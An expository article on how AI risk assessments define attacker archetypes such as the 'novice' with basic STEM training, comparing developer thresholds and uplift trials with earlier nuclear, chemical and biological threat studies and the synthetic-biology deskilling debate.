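# Attacker archetypes in AI misuse studies and risk thresholds

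## What an attacker archetype is and where it enters AI risk assessment

An attacker archetype is a simplified profile of the person or group that an assessor assumes will misuse an AI system, such as a novice with a science degree or a well-funded team of specialists. AI developers and outside researchers use these profiles to assess the risk of cyberattacks and whether a model could help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They need a profile because the value of a model's answer can depend on who receives it. A chatbot's clear explanation of a standard laboratory method may teach a history student a lot and a working microbiologist nothing.

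The practice raises two questions. The first is whether the archetypes resemble the people who have actually sought such weapons or misused AI systems. The second is what an assessor loses by picking one archetype over another. On the second question, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that nobody can reliably interpret a test result without a stated attacker, or compare two results that assume different attackers, even when both laboratories appear to be measuring the same risk.

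### What the label bundles together

People who call an attacker a "novice" tend to make assumptions about the attacker's money, helpers, equipment and time as well as their knowledge, though these need not go together. Zhang describes an attacker by six separate capacities: skill with AI tools, prior knowledge of the harmful field, the organisation around the attacker, the equipment and facilities they already have, money, and time.

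Assessors should also separate an attacker's prior knowledge of a subject from the practical skill to apply it. Much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or from colleagues and which written instructions do not fully convey. Someone can memorise a protocol for growing cells and still be unable to tell by eye whether the cells in the dish are healthy. A well-read person can therefore be a beginner at the bench, so "novice" could mean someone who lacks knowledge of the subject or someone who lacks only practical skill.

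Attackers with access to a good laboratory don't always have money, as with a university technician who has no budget, and rich amateurs may have no laboratory. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, sorts possible biological attackers into five types. The two types that work alone or in very small groups have the same budget, $10,000 to $1 million, but differ in education (at most an undergraduate degree versus a relevant PhD) and facilities (a home set-up versus possible access to a university facility). Above that level, team size, number of doctorates, quality of facilities and budget all increase together, up to a world-class team that may have state backing. A rich organisation with hardly any scientists doesn't clearly fit any of the five types.

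Organisation matters because a person working alone has to do every job, while a group can divide the work and carry on when one member fails. The time an attacker spends depends partly on their will to continue. Righetti estimates that, of the lone attackers who would spend a month trying to make a biological weapon, only about a third would keep going for three months and about one in twelve for a year. These rough estimates draw on terrorist case studies and surveys of experts and forecasters, and they have wide ranges.

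Zhang's six leave out intent because they describe only what an attacker can do. Most archetypes assume intent, which is convenient but hides how unusual the imagined person may be. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out an argument by the writer Holden Karnofsky that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who would like to use one overlap little or not at all, and that the worry about AI is that it could give the second group the skills of the first. On this account, almost nobody would fit the "malicious expert" archetype, because it requires both the skills and the intent.

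Assessors who reduce all this to one label usually pick education. Righetti explains that the existing literature covers expertise extensively and that data are available. In a footnote, Righetti adds that one could equally sort people by wealth or initiative. Governments publish statistics on degrees but not on initiative, so the archetype partly reflects which data already exist.

### The terms of an assessment

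Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with an AI system than without it. If five people in a hundred can finish a task using a search engine, and eight can when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is three percentage points. The search engine is the counterfactual baseline, meaning the tools and help that the assessor assumes the attacker has without the AI system being assessed. Uplift depends on this baseline, so the same new chatbot adds more for someone who has only a search engine than for someone who already uses last year's chatbot.

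Assessors disagree on what this baseline should be. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices uses the tools available in 2021, whereas researchers who run experiments usually compare against today's internet with chatbots blocked. Even a chosen baseline is hard to measure. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts listed tacit knowledge, uncertain biological data and differences between settings among the factors that make AI's contribution difficult to quantify. If nobody knows how often unaided beginners succeed in the lab, assessors cannot calculate precisely how much AI improves their chances.

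A safety policy is a developer's published framework of thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary and which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Such policies often rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability that oblige the developer, under its own policy, to strengthen its safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed the safeguards required if a model could give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with CBRN weapons. Several developers have two thresholds, a lower one for helping people with basic training produce known weapons and an upper one for helping experts or well-resourced teams produce novel ones.

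A capability threshold measures risk only indirectly. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call model capability an imperfect proxy for risk in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. We can know that a model can help a certain type of person without knowing how many such people exist, how many of them want the help, or how much it would enable them to do.

How far AI assistance takes an attacker depends on the attack chain, the sequence of stages an attacker must complete between planning an attack and causing harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide a biological attack into six stages. Some depend mainly on information, and others on materials, manual skill or avoiding detection. Because the attacker must complete every stage, extensive help with information may make little difference to someone who can't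 do the laboratory work. A trained biologist acting alone might be able to do that work but not know how to avoid detection. The choice of archetype therefore determines which stages look like obstacles, and so which kinds of AI assistance look dangerous.

### The science graduate in a threshold, a trial and a head count

One archetype, the person with a basic science education, appears at three points in an assessment: the wording of a threshold, the recruitment of people for an experiment, and the number of possible attackers used in a risk estimate.

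In a threshold, the archetype is only a verbal description. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) as its example of a basic technical background. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic background that is *relevant*, which may or may not include an engineer, and Google DeepMind describes its attackers by their resources and does not mention education. Anterola and colleagues map all three onto a single actor, a novice with basic STEM training, but warn that the three agree only in wording, which gives little to measure. The description determines whose improvement counts, so a model that helped only people with doctorates would not cross the lower threshold, however much it helped them.

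In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have an AI system with people who do not, on tasks that represent part of an attack. They cannot recruit attackers, so they recruit other participants and take their performance to represent the archetype's. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) enrolled 153 adults from the Boston area. Participants did not need a degree, and they counted as novices if they had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Of those who joined, 81% were undergraduates, who presumably did not yet have the degree that Anthropic gives as its example. Half of all participants came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences, and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere.

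These novices also had advantages that are not part of any threshold. They worked alone, without teachers or messaging, as a solitary attacker would, but in a fully equipped laboratory and for an hourly wage, with a bonus at the end. The researchers also gave everyone four hours of training in using chatbots. About 84% of participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions over eight weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Righetti's guess about how quickly real attackers give up. An attacker would have to persist without the wage and schedule that kept participants attending.

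Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also used the word "novices" in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, but for rather different people. They accepted participants who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. Some had already evaluated language models or written prompts for them, so not all of these biology novices were new to AI. Zhang and colleagues reported a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy from AI access, whereas Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed the core laboratory work. The most likely explanation is that Zhang's participants solved problems on a computer while Hong's worked at a laboratory bench. A reader who sees only "novices" in both summaries could easily think the two results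 contradict each other.

The third use treats the archetype as a population. Early writers on AI and biological weapons did this loosely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) estimated that 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and treated the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to their number. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) similarly inferred a dramatic rise in the number of people capable of mass killing from what students with no life-science training could do with a chatbot. Risk rises in proportion to the number of capable people only if the newly capable are as likely to want a massacre as those who were capable before, an assumption that needs its own argument.

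Righetti makes a more careful count, starting from the roughly 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees that US colleges award each year. Multiplying by about 25 effective year-groups of working age gives roughly 11 million people. Righetti keeps only those with enough spare money to buy the equipment, scales the result up to the world, and arrives at about 20 million, with a range of 10 to 40 million. The same method gives about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 200 million others. These sizes alone explain much of the interest in novices, because if one in a hundred of the STEM graduates could do the work, they would outnumber all the PhDs. Righetti then applies separate rates for ability, for getting past practical obstacles such as detection, and for intent. The rate for intent is so low that, of the 20 million, fewer than one person a year would be expected to try.

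The phrase "a person with a basic science education" has by this point changed meaning more than once, and the changes are easiest to see with specific people. In the table, we assume that all three people could afford the equipment.

| Person | Within Anthropic's example of a basic technical background? | Eligible for the Boston laboratory trial? | Group in Righetti's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science graduate, never in a laboratory | Yes | Yes | STEM bachelor's degree |
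| Biology graduate with a term's practice in the relevant techniques | Yes | No | STEM bachelor's degree |
| Philosophy student, never in a laboratory | Not on a plain reading | Yes | Other |

The biology graduate, surely the best placed of the three to attempt an attack, is excluded at the recruitment stage but included in the head count, and the reverse is true of the philosophy student. The terminology is also inconsistent. Righetti's report counts people who hold bachelor's degrees, while the web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* calls them "STEM undergraduates", which many readers will take to mean students.

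This matters most when someone tries to join the steps together, as Righetti proposes. One warning sign in the report is a trial in which AI access raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who complete a demanding laboratory virology task. Righetti also co-authored the Boston trial, the nearest thing to such an experiment, but its participants were not a sample of STEM graduates. It is hard to tell which way the mismatch biases the result. Excluding people with laboratory practice and admitting humanities students probably lowered the share who succeeded, while a ready-made laboratory and paid attendance probably raised it. It is even less clear how these factors affected the difference in success between people with AI and people without it.

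Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience changed the effect of AI access and found no sign that it did. But they could run the check on only one task, and their entry rule had already excluded most experienced people.

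## Attacker profiles in nuclear and terrorism assessments before AI

Researchers have used stand-in participants for at least sixty years. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design an atomic bomb from published sources. Four countries had the bomb by then, and analysts called the next one the "Nth country". In 1963, President Kennedy had warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

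### Livermore's physicists as a small country

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists, new to nuclear weapons, could produce a credible design using only unclassified material. The imagined attacker was a government with limited resources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified US records, quotes the experiment's operating rules, under which a small number of the weapons should give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

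The physicists had to avoid classified information and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case a committee member's raised eyebrow revealed that they were on the right track. The work took three years instead of the planned one. David Pipkorn, one of the original pair, left, and David Dobson finished the design with Robert Selden, who had joined in 1965. The two then spent months briefing agencies such as the CIA. They learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that their bomb would probably have worked, with a blast of the same order as Hiroshima's.

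The experiment tested only design, one stage of the attack chain, and assumed that the country would supply everything else. An appendix to the laboratory's report estimated that a plant to produce the nuclear material would typically cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff, all in 1960s dollars. The experiment therefore gave good evidence that secrecy about design would not stop a determined government, but very little evidence about a group without a reactor.

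The physicists were also unusual. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested not. Livermore selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and he placed the three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They had the laboratory's library and computer support, and their report recorded possible leaks of secret information, which government censors later blacked out. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, objected that the physicists had picked the harder of two known types of bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem, and that a government in a hurry might not choose for that reason. Any study with stand-in participants can have this problem, since participants bring their own motives as well as their skills.

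Secrecy made it easy for these qualifications to get lost. Frank told his audiences that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used open sources and that they had succeeded. An internal State Department announcement described "three young PhD physicists, working part-time", which was accurate but left out how Livermore had chosen them. When journalists interviewed Dobson and Selden in 2003, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* titled its article "No Experience Necessary" and the *Guardian* titled its own "How Two Students Built an A-Bomb". Both titles omitted that the researchers were highly selected and had been standing in for a government. Selden himself was more careful and thought a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

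### From one undergraduate to a team of specialists

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who by his own account was close to failing, wrote a paper on how to design an atomic bomb, hoping to show that terrorists could do it too. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise the project on the condition that he would not give Phillips any secret information. Phillips got an A and a good deal of press attention. He later said that a Pakistani official had tried to obtain a copy, which, if true, means that the first known attempt to acquire the design came from a government.

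Phillips's attacker was a lone amateur with some university physics and far less training than the Livermore physicists. The evidence was also much weaker, because Phillips's design was only graded as a student paper, whereas specialists assessed the finished Livermore design. He had no nuclear material and built nothing, so the paper could not show that he could turn a design into a device. Dyson made a narrower and more defensible claim than the headlines did when he wrote in *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) that he was frightened by how quickly and easily a 20-year-old had gathered the information.

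Some professionals had also taken the lone bomb-maker seriously. In *Nuclear Theft* (1974), the lawyer Mason Willrich and Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos weapons designer, allowed that in some conceivable circumstances one person working alone might design and build a crude bomb. Taylor later joined four other Los Alamos veterans, led by Carson Mark, in writing *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Mark et al., 1987), which assumed that the work would need a team. The number of specialists would depend on their backgrounds, but it "could scarcely be fewer than three or four" and might well have to be more.

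Mark and colleagues wrote that, besides changing the group's size, the organisers would have to choose people for their willingness as well as their knowledge and experience, though money or coercion might make up for some reluctance. They added that these qualities have little to do with the paramilitary skill usually associated with terrorists. A group that can storm a building may have no technical specialists, who are themselves unlikely to be good at such attacks, so someone has to bring the two kinds of people together and keep them working in secret. An archetype that rates only one person's education omits this organising work.

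Mark and colleagues gave a professional judgement without running an experiment, and outsiders have to take much of it on trust because much of their reasoning is secret. They did not estimate how often a suitable team might form. They thought a crude device was feasible for a group that met a demanding list of requirements. They were most doubtful about sophisticated weapons, which they considered out of reach for a "fly-by-night terrorist group" but conceivable with a state's support. Some later users made this conclusion sound less alarming than it was. For example, a file of debating evidence from the University of Vermont puts the passage on sophisticated weapons under a heading that describes nuclear devices in general as beyond terrorists' abilities.

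Later assessments still assumed that the attacker would be a team. In *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn and Kuznetsov consider it plausible that a "technically sophisticated group" could make and detonate a crude bomb if it could get enough nuclear material. Judging how serious the threat is would also require knowing how many groups are technically sophisticated and how likely any of them is to get the material.

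Tacit knowledge explains much of the difference between Phillips's attacker and Mark's. In the 1960s, Frank told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The same disagreement recurred decades later in the dispute over synthetic biology and amateurs. Neither the Livermore physicists nor Phillips had to build anything, so neither case could settle the disagreement.

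### The design basis threat

People who guard nuclear sites need to know what kind of attacker to prepare for before they can decide how many guards to hire and how thick to build the walls. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, specifies the attacker in a "design basis threat". *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* defines this as a general description of the attributes of potential adversaries against whom a site's protection must defend "with high assurance". The design basis threat has been part of US regulations since 1979.

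The current text, *Purpose and scope* (section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), covers sabotage that would release radiation and the theft of material usable in weapons. The attackers it describes are well trained, including in military skills, and "willing to kill or be killed". They know enough to find the equipment that matters, they have automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, and they can attack as one group or several. An insider may also help them passively, such as by giving information, or actively, such as by disabling alarms or joining the attack. The rule lists an internal threat as a separate item, so the site must defend against a disloyal employee whether or not outsiders also attack. It also lists vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

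Unlike "novice", this description lists the attacker's traits separately, so a reader can dispute what the rule assumes about training, knowledge, commitment, equipment or inside help without disputing the rest. It omits education and money, presumably because knowing about them would do little to help a guard facing an armed intruder.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which last revised the rule, explains how the Commission arrived at this attacker. Its staff compared the sizes of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. They looked separately at the small number of attacks on protected facilities and at terrorists' training manuals. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies then reviewed the result. Members of the public argued that sites should face at least 19 attackers, as on 11 September 2001.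 The Commission replied that one official US report described that day as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI treated it as a single act by four teams. The day therefore adds either four small groups or one large group to the data, depending on which description an analyst follows.

The public cannot see the resulting number of attackers. The Commission removed the phrases "several persons" and "small group" from the earlier rule as highly subjective. It put details such as exact weapons in restricted documents, which it can update without changing the rule. This protects the sites, but it also prevents people who live near a reactor from checking whether the official attacker is strong enough.

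### Why the official attacker is not a forecast

The design basis threat rests on evidence about real attackers, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it as the set of features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". It therefore reflects a decision about responsibility as well as danger, and is not simply a prediction of who will attack. The Commission said expressly that it did not intend to cover the worst case or every conceivable attack, since there is no limit to the attacks one can conceive.

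About 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule asked for protection against air attack, and many wanted a shield of steel beams and cables around each plant. The Commission left air attack out of the design basis threat because shooting down an airliner takes military weapons, which it said a private guard force should not have. It did not consider the threat negligible, and it had ordered plants to prepare for the effects of a crash. The omission therefore reflects a judgment about who should stop an aircraft and is not evidence that an attack is unlikely.

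The Commission treated insiders similarly. A commenter wanted the insider category to include National Guard soldiers and emergency workers who might betray a site. The Commission declined because they are not plant employees and it has no authority over them. The rule would therefore count a traitor who came in with an emergency crew as an outside attacker, although the traitor's legal employer would hardly matter for predicting an attack.

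The International Atomic Energy Agency's security guide for governments, *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), describes the same separation as a procedure. Authorities first assess which adversaries exist, both insiders and outsiders, and what they can do. They then decide which of these capabilities the operator must be able to defeat, taking policy and cost into account. The state remains responsible for threats above that level. The assessment can be mistaken about the facts, but the second step is a choice, so neither a decade without attacks nor an attack by a stronger force shows that it was wrong.

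The standard provides a test that a site can pass or fail. Mock attackers with the specified abilities try to get in, and they may study the site's defences first and concentrate their force where it will be most effective. AI developers' capability thresholds are closer to this kind of standard than to a forecast, because the developer specifies the attacker, though in much less detail.

A government can change the duty to defend without changing the attacker, as a June 2026 proposal shows. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), reactor sites would still have to protect themselves against the threat in section 73.1, but the required standard would change from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance", which the Commission had declared functionally equivalent in 2016. The proposal would remove the fixed minimum of ten armed responders and let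 a site rely entirely on police or other outside forces if the Commission approved. Some separate stores of used fuel would no longer have to defend against the design basis threat, on the ground that they pose less risk than a reactor, although the same terrorists could still attack them.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected strongly in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). It argued that local police are a poor substitute for trained guards, and that the proposal would no longer require sites to prevent some attacks with worse consequences than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Commission maintains that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent serious damage to the reactor core and sabotage of used fuel. Both sides can accept the same description of the attacker and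 still disagree about how certain it must be that a site can stop him.

### Chemical and biological attackers

Analysts of chemical and biological weapons had no equivalent of the site fence, and for a long time they usually assumed the attacker was a state. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology until 1995, published two reports in 1993, *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Both dealt mainly with national governments. They compared how hard each kind of weapon would be for a country to acquire and how visible the effort would be to outsiders, and found nuclear weapons the hardest to acquire. They also distinguished the ability to make a dangerous agent from the ability to turn it into a usable weapon, a distinction that later writing often dropped.

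The reports also separated capability from intention. Many countries had enough industry to start a weapons programme but few wanted one, so capability alone did not make a country a likely attacker. The reports paid far less attention to small groups. They judged what was easy for a government with factories and salaried scientists, so a reader would need to revise those judgements before applying them to terrorists.

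Officials became more interested in small groups after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. A few years later, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran Project Bacchus, in which a team set up a small biological production plant in Nevada with commercially available equipment. The project tested whether people could assemble such a plant unnoticed, and whether it would give off signs that intelligence agencies could learn to detect. Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad disclosed the project in 2001 in the *New York Times* and their book *Germs*, and reported that the team succeeded for about $1.6 million. The plant produced only harmless substitutes for a weapon agent.

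Project Bacchus went further than the Nth Country Experiment by requiring its team to make something. As a model of terrorists, it had familiar weaknesses. The team worked for the government on a government-controlled site, and its members did not risk prison if a supplier called the police. They had nobody to hide from at home and no reason to suspect one another. The project supports the claim that a competent, funded team could put together a plant without attracting notice. It doesn't show whether terrorists could recruit such a team. The team did not make a weapon or carry out an attack, so the project did not test those stages.

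### Attackers who respond to defences

After 2001, the US government wanted an overall assessment of the risk. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats, and in 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram whose branches represent possible courses of events, each with a probability. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions, such as their choice of agent and type of target, and for their chances of success. Computer models then estimated the consequences. Because the branches covered different choices an attacker might make, analysts didn't have to choose a single attacker archetype.

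The department asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to review the method. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), recommended that the government not base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its faults. The committee found that the data did not justify the model's complexity or the apparent precision of its results. Its central criticism was that the event tree treated a terrorist's choice as an event with a fixed probability, like the failure of a valve, even though a terrorist may learn what the government has prepared for and do something else.

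Suppose, for example, that terrorists can choose between two kinds of attack, one that would kill 1,000 people and one that would kill 800, and experts give the first a 60% chance of being chosen and the second 40%. The expected toll of an attack is 920 deaths. The government then buys a treatment that cuts the toll of the first kind to 100. If the probabilities are held fixed, the expected toll falls to 380. But if the terrorists learn of the treatment and switch to the second kind, it falls only to 800.

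The committee wanted analysts to model attackers who pick whatever best serves their aims given the defences in place. Analysts would then calculate the probabilities of the attackers' choices instead of entering them as inputs. The mock attackers at nuclear sites already behaved a little like these modelled attackers when they looked for the weak point in a plant's defences.

The remedy also assumes a particular type of attacker, one who always finds the best remaining option. Such an attacker must know what the defences are and be able to change plans easily. A state programme might manage this, but a small group that has spent a year learning one method, and still does it badly, probably can't. A model that assumes the group can switch freely will overestimate its abilities. In a 2010 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Barry Ezell and colleagues responded to criticism of the department's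 method by arguing that terrorism risk analysis was too new for any single approach to be enough.

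## The amateur biologist and the dispute over deskilling

In the 2000s, bioterrorism analysts began to worry about attackers who had never worked in a professional laboratory. Synthetic biology, then a new field, aims to make living things easier to engineer. If it succeeded, these amateurs might be able to build dangerous organisms too.

Much of this image came from the field's own promoters. Thomas Knight of MIT and Drew Endy of Stanford wanted biologists to assemble organisms from standard pieces of DNA, as engineers build circuits from electronic components, and to share the pieces freely. iGEM, a student competition to build with these parts, started in 2003 and attracted 118 teams from 26 countries in 2010. In 2008, amateurs in Massachusetts founded DIYbio, a network for hobby biologists. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, also recalls that Freeman Dyson,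 the physicist who had supervised Phillips's bomb paper, predicted that children would one day play games in which they bred real plants and animals.

Security writers believed the promise and worried about its consequences. *Life from Scratch*, a 2004 editorial in The New Atlantis, predicted that the necessary knowledge would soon be available to people with "rudimentary training and few credentials". This is a claim about deskilling, the idea that new technology lets less skilled people do what once required experts.

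Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, noticed that the deskilling claim put synthetic biologists in an awkward position. Their field can become the engineering discipline its promoters advertise only by removing the need for tacit knowledge, but that would also make biology easier for outsiders to misuse. A companion article, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), describes deskilling as something that leading synthetic biologists advocate and security officials fear. Both groups therefore had reasons to repeat the claim before anyone had tested it.

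### The lone operator and the biohacker

*The Promise and Perils of Synthetic Biology* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2006) describes two kinds of people who might misuse the field. One is the "lone operator", a highly trained molecular biologist with an obsessive grudge against particular people or society as a whole. Tucker and Zilinskas suggested that Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the "Unabomber", might have fitted this profile if he had been a microbiologist, and that whoever sent the anthrax letters of 2001 perhaps did fit it. Such a person would already have the skills and access to equipment, and the police would be unlikely to find them because they would have no accomplices.

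Tucker and Zilinskas's "biohacker" builds organisms out of curiosity or to show off, as many writers of computer viruses did, and does not necessarily mean any harm. Few such people could have existed in 2006, when Tucker and Zilinskas estimated that probably fewer than 500 people, all in the research community, could misuse synthetic biology. They expected the number to grow quickly as researchers joined the field, companies turned its tools into kits and colleges taught its methods.

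Deskilling matters much more for the biohacker than for the lone operator, who is dangerous because he is already trained. The authors, however, thought the primary threat came from state weapons programmes. They doubted that synthetic biology would dramatically increase bioterrorism, because making a pathogen is only one part of making a weapon.

Later writers sometimes dropped these qualifications. Jefferson and colleagues quote the passage on biohackers to illustrate a "myth" about dangerous amateurs, although the same article had expressed those doubts. The word "biohacker", which had meant a curious hobbyist, also came to imply malicious intent, without any new evidence about hobbyists. Tucker (2008), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worried about biohackers who would exploit biotechnology "for malicious purposes", and a year later a European ethics group listed "bio-hacking"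 beside "garage terrorism". By 2011, Tucker thought the worst scenarios were probably exaggerated, because hobbyists generally lack the facilities and colleagues that the work requires.

In *World at Risk* (2008), a US commission chaired by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent advised the government to worry less about terrorists becoming biologists than about biologists becoming terrorists. The commission accepted that terrorists had rudimentary biological skills but thought they could improve them by recruiting scientists. On this view, the main limit on attacks is how few trained people intend harm, so monitoring hobbyists would miss most of the danger.

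The report is better known for its forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that terrorists produced only relatively crude weapons in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That record counts against the commission's sense of urgency, but it doesn't show that the commission picked the wrong archetype, since skilled scientists who want to kill could be so rare that none would succeed in twenty years.

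Other American politicians who warned that bioterrorism was a serious danger imagined attackers with very different levels of skill, as quotations collected by Jefferson and colleagues show. Bill Frist, then Senate majority leader, warned of "a few technicians of middling skill" with a few thousand dollars of equipment. In 2011, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton spoke of a crude weapon that required only college-level chemistry and biology. Graham and Talent warned that same year of a small team with graduate training in several disciplines. Evidence that such a team could succeed would not show that Frist's technicians could.

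### Why some experts expected the skill barrier to fall

Deskilling has happened in parts of biology. Tucker reports that undergraduates and even advanced high-school students can now use some methods of copying and joining DNA that only specialists could once use. Christopher Chyba of Princeton expected whole-genome synthesis to follow the same course, as companies automated the process and sold tools that people could use without understanding how they worked. Gerald Epstein, a security analyst, saw the technique spreading from a few leading research groups to anyone with basic laboratory training who could buy a kit.

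In 2007, Epstein, Endy and two co-authors predicted that within ten years it might be easier to synthesise almost any disease-causing virus than to get it some other way. They did not say that people with only basic training would be among the first to do it, and a technique can become routine for professionals long before amateurs can manage it.

Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr went further in 2009, arguing that synthetic biologists were deliberately trying to remove the need for tacit knowledge, and that this need was one of the most important remaining barriers to biological weapons. Their first claim describes the field's ambition fairly, but biologists were far from achieving it, because many of the standard parts behaved differently from one type of cell to another or failed when combined.

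Promises of deskilling have also failed before. Helen Anne Curry, a historian of science, has studied the plant breeding of 1925 to 1955, when agricultural businesses promised that amateur gardeners would soon use radiation and chemicals to create new varieties. Breeders did produce new roses and orchids, but the methods never reached amateurs as promised. A technique can therefore succeed without spreading to the public, although some, such as DNA copying, do spread. Neither example is enough to predict whether whole-genome synthesis will spread.

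Tucker proposed a more useful way to settle the matter, which was to ask whether deskilling affects the steps that now depend on tacit knowledge. A kit that simplifies a step beginners could already do does not help an amateur who is stuck at a later one.

### What written instructions leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, which Jefferson and colleagues call weak, somatic and collective. To see how they differ, suppose a beginner has to measure out tiny, equal drops of coloured water with a micropipette, a hand-held device worked by a thumb button.

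An experienced technician may know a trick that the instructions omit, such as the best angle for holding the pipette. This is weak tacit knowledge, because she could write it down but hasn't. She also has a feel for how hard and how fast to press, which is somatic knowledge. She can describe it, but a beginner will still need practice. If the drops are then used in a larger experiment and the results look odd, a biologist, an engineer and a statistician may have to work out together whether the fault lies in the pipetting, the machine or the analysis. The knowledge they develop together is collective, and a new team would have to rebuild much of it.

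Real beginners do struggle with this exercise. When an amateur group in Manchester compared a home-made machine for copying DNA with commercial ones, its members found moving their samples with a micropipette the hardest part. The more experienced members said it had taken weeks to learn the proper technique. Needing weeks of practice is a serious obstacle for someone who has only weekends, but a much smaller one for someone prepared to spend a year.

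Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, found the same problem among professionals. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators took their paper as a recipe that terrorists could follow. Vogel interviewed the researchers and learned that one preparation step depended on craft skills they had acquired over years. Their published protocols did not show how difficult the step was, and anyone who got it wrong could not reproduce the experiment.

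Vogel's study shows that a published method can omit something essential even when its authors hide nothing, but it is weaker evidence about how long the omission will stop others from using the method. Once Vogel had identified the difficult step, other scientists knew what to practise, and somebody could in principle explain it better. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published films of laboratory methods since 2006 to show what written methods leave out. Tucker treats the journal as a sign that tacit knowledge was becoming more important, but the films also give some of that knowledge to people who have never met the experimenter. Revill and Jefferson think security debates often neglect tacit knowledge, but they accept that information technology has partly eroded it.

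### Students and hobbyists in practice

Jefferson and colleagues describe five "myths" about synthetic biology: that the field is deskilling biology, that hobbyists could supply terrorists with knowledge and equipment, that cheap DNA makes weapons easy to produce, that terrorists could design radically new pathogens, and that terrorists want to cause mass casualties. By "myth" they mean a misleading assumption that shapes policy, and they state that they are not denying that a threat exists.

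Their best evidence on the first myth concerns iGEM, whose student teams should benefit most clearly from any deskilling. Researchers who followed the teams found that senior academics gave them a lot of guidance and that students with biological training tended to do most of the laboratory work. One student hoped to combine computer modelling with laboratory work but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics. Another researcher, Cockerton, watched two teams go through many cycles of failed experiments, partly because standard parts that worked in one laboratory often failed in another.

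These observations date from around 2009 to 2011 and concern students on short projects, so they cannot show what a determined person could do with more time. But the students had advantages an attacker would lack, including expert supervisors and no need for secrecy. Their difficulties are strong evidence against the claim that anyone could already engineer biology, and weaker evidence against the claim that persistent people with better tools might learn to.

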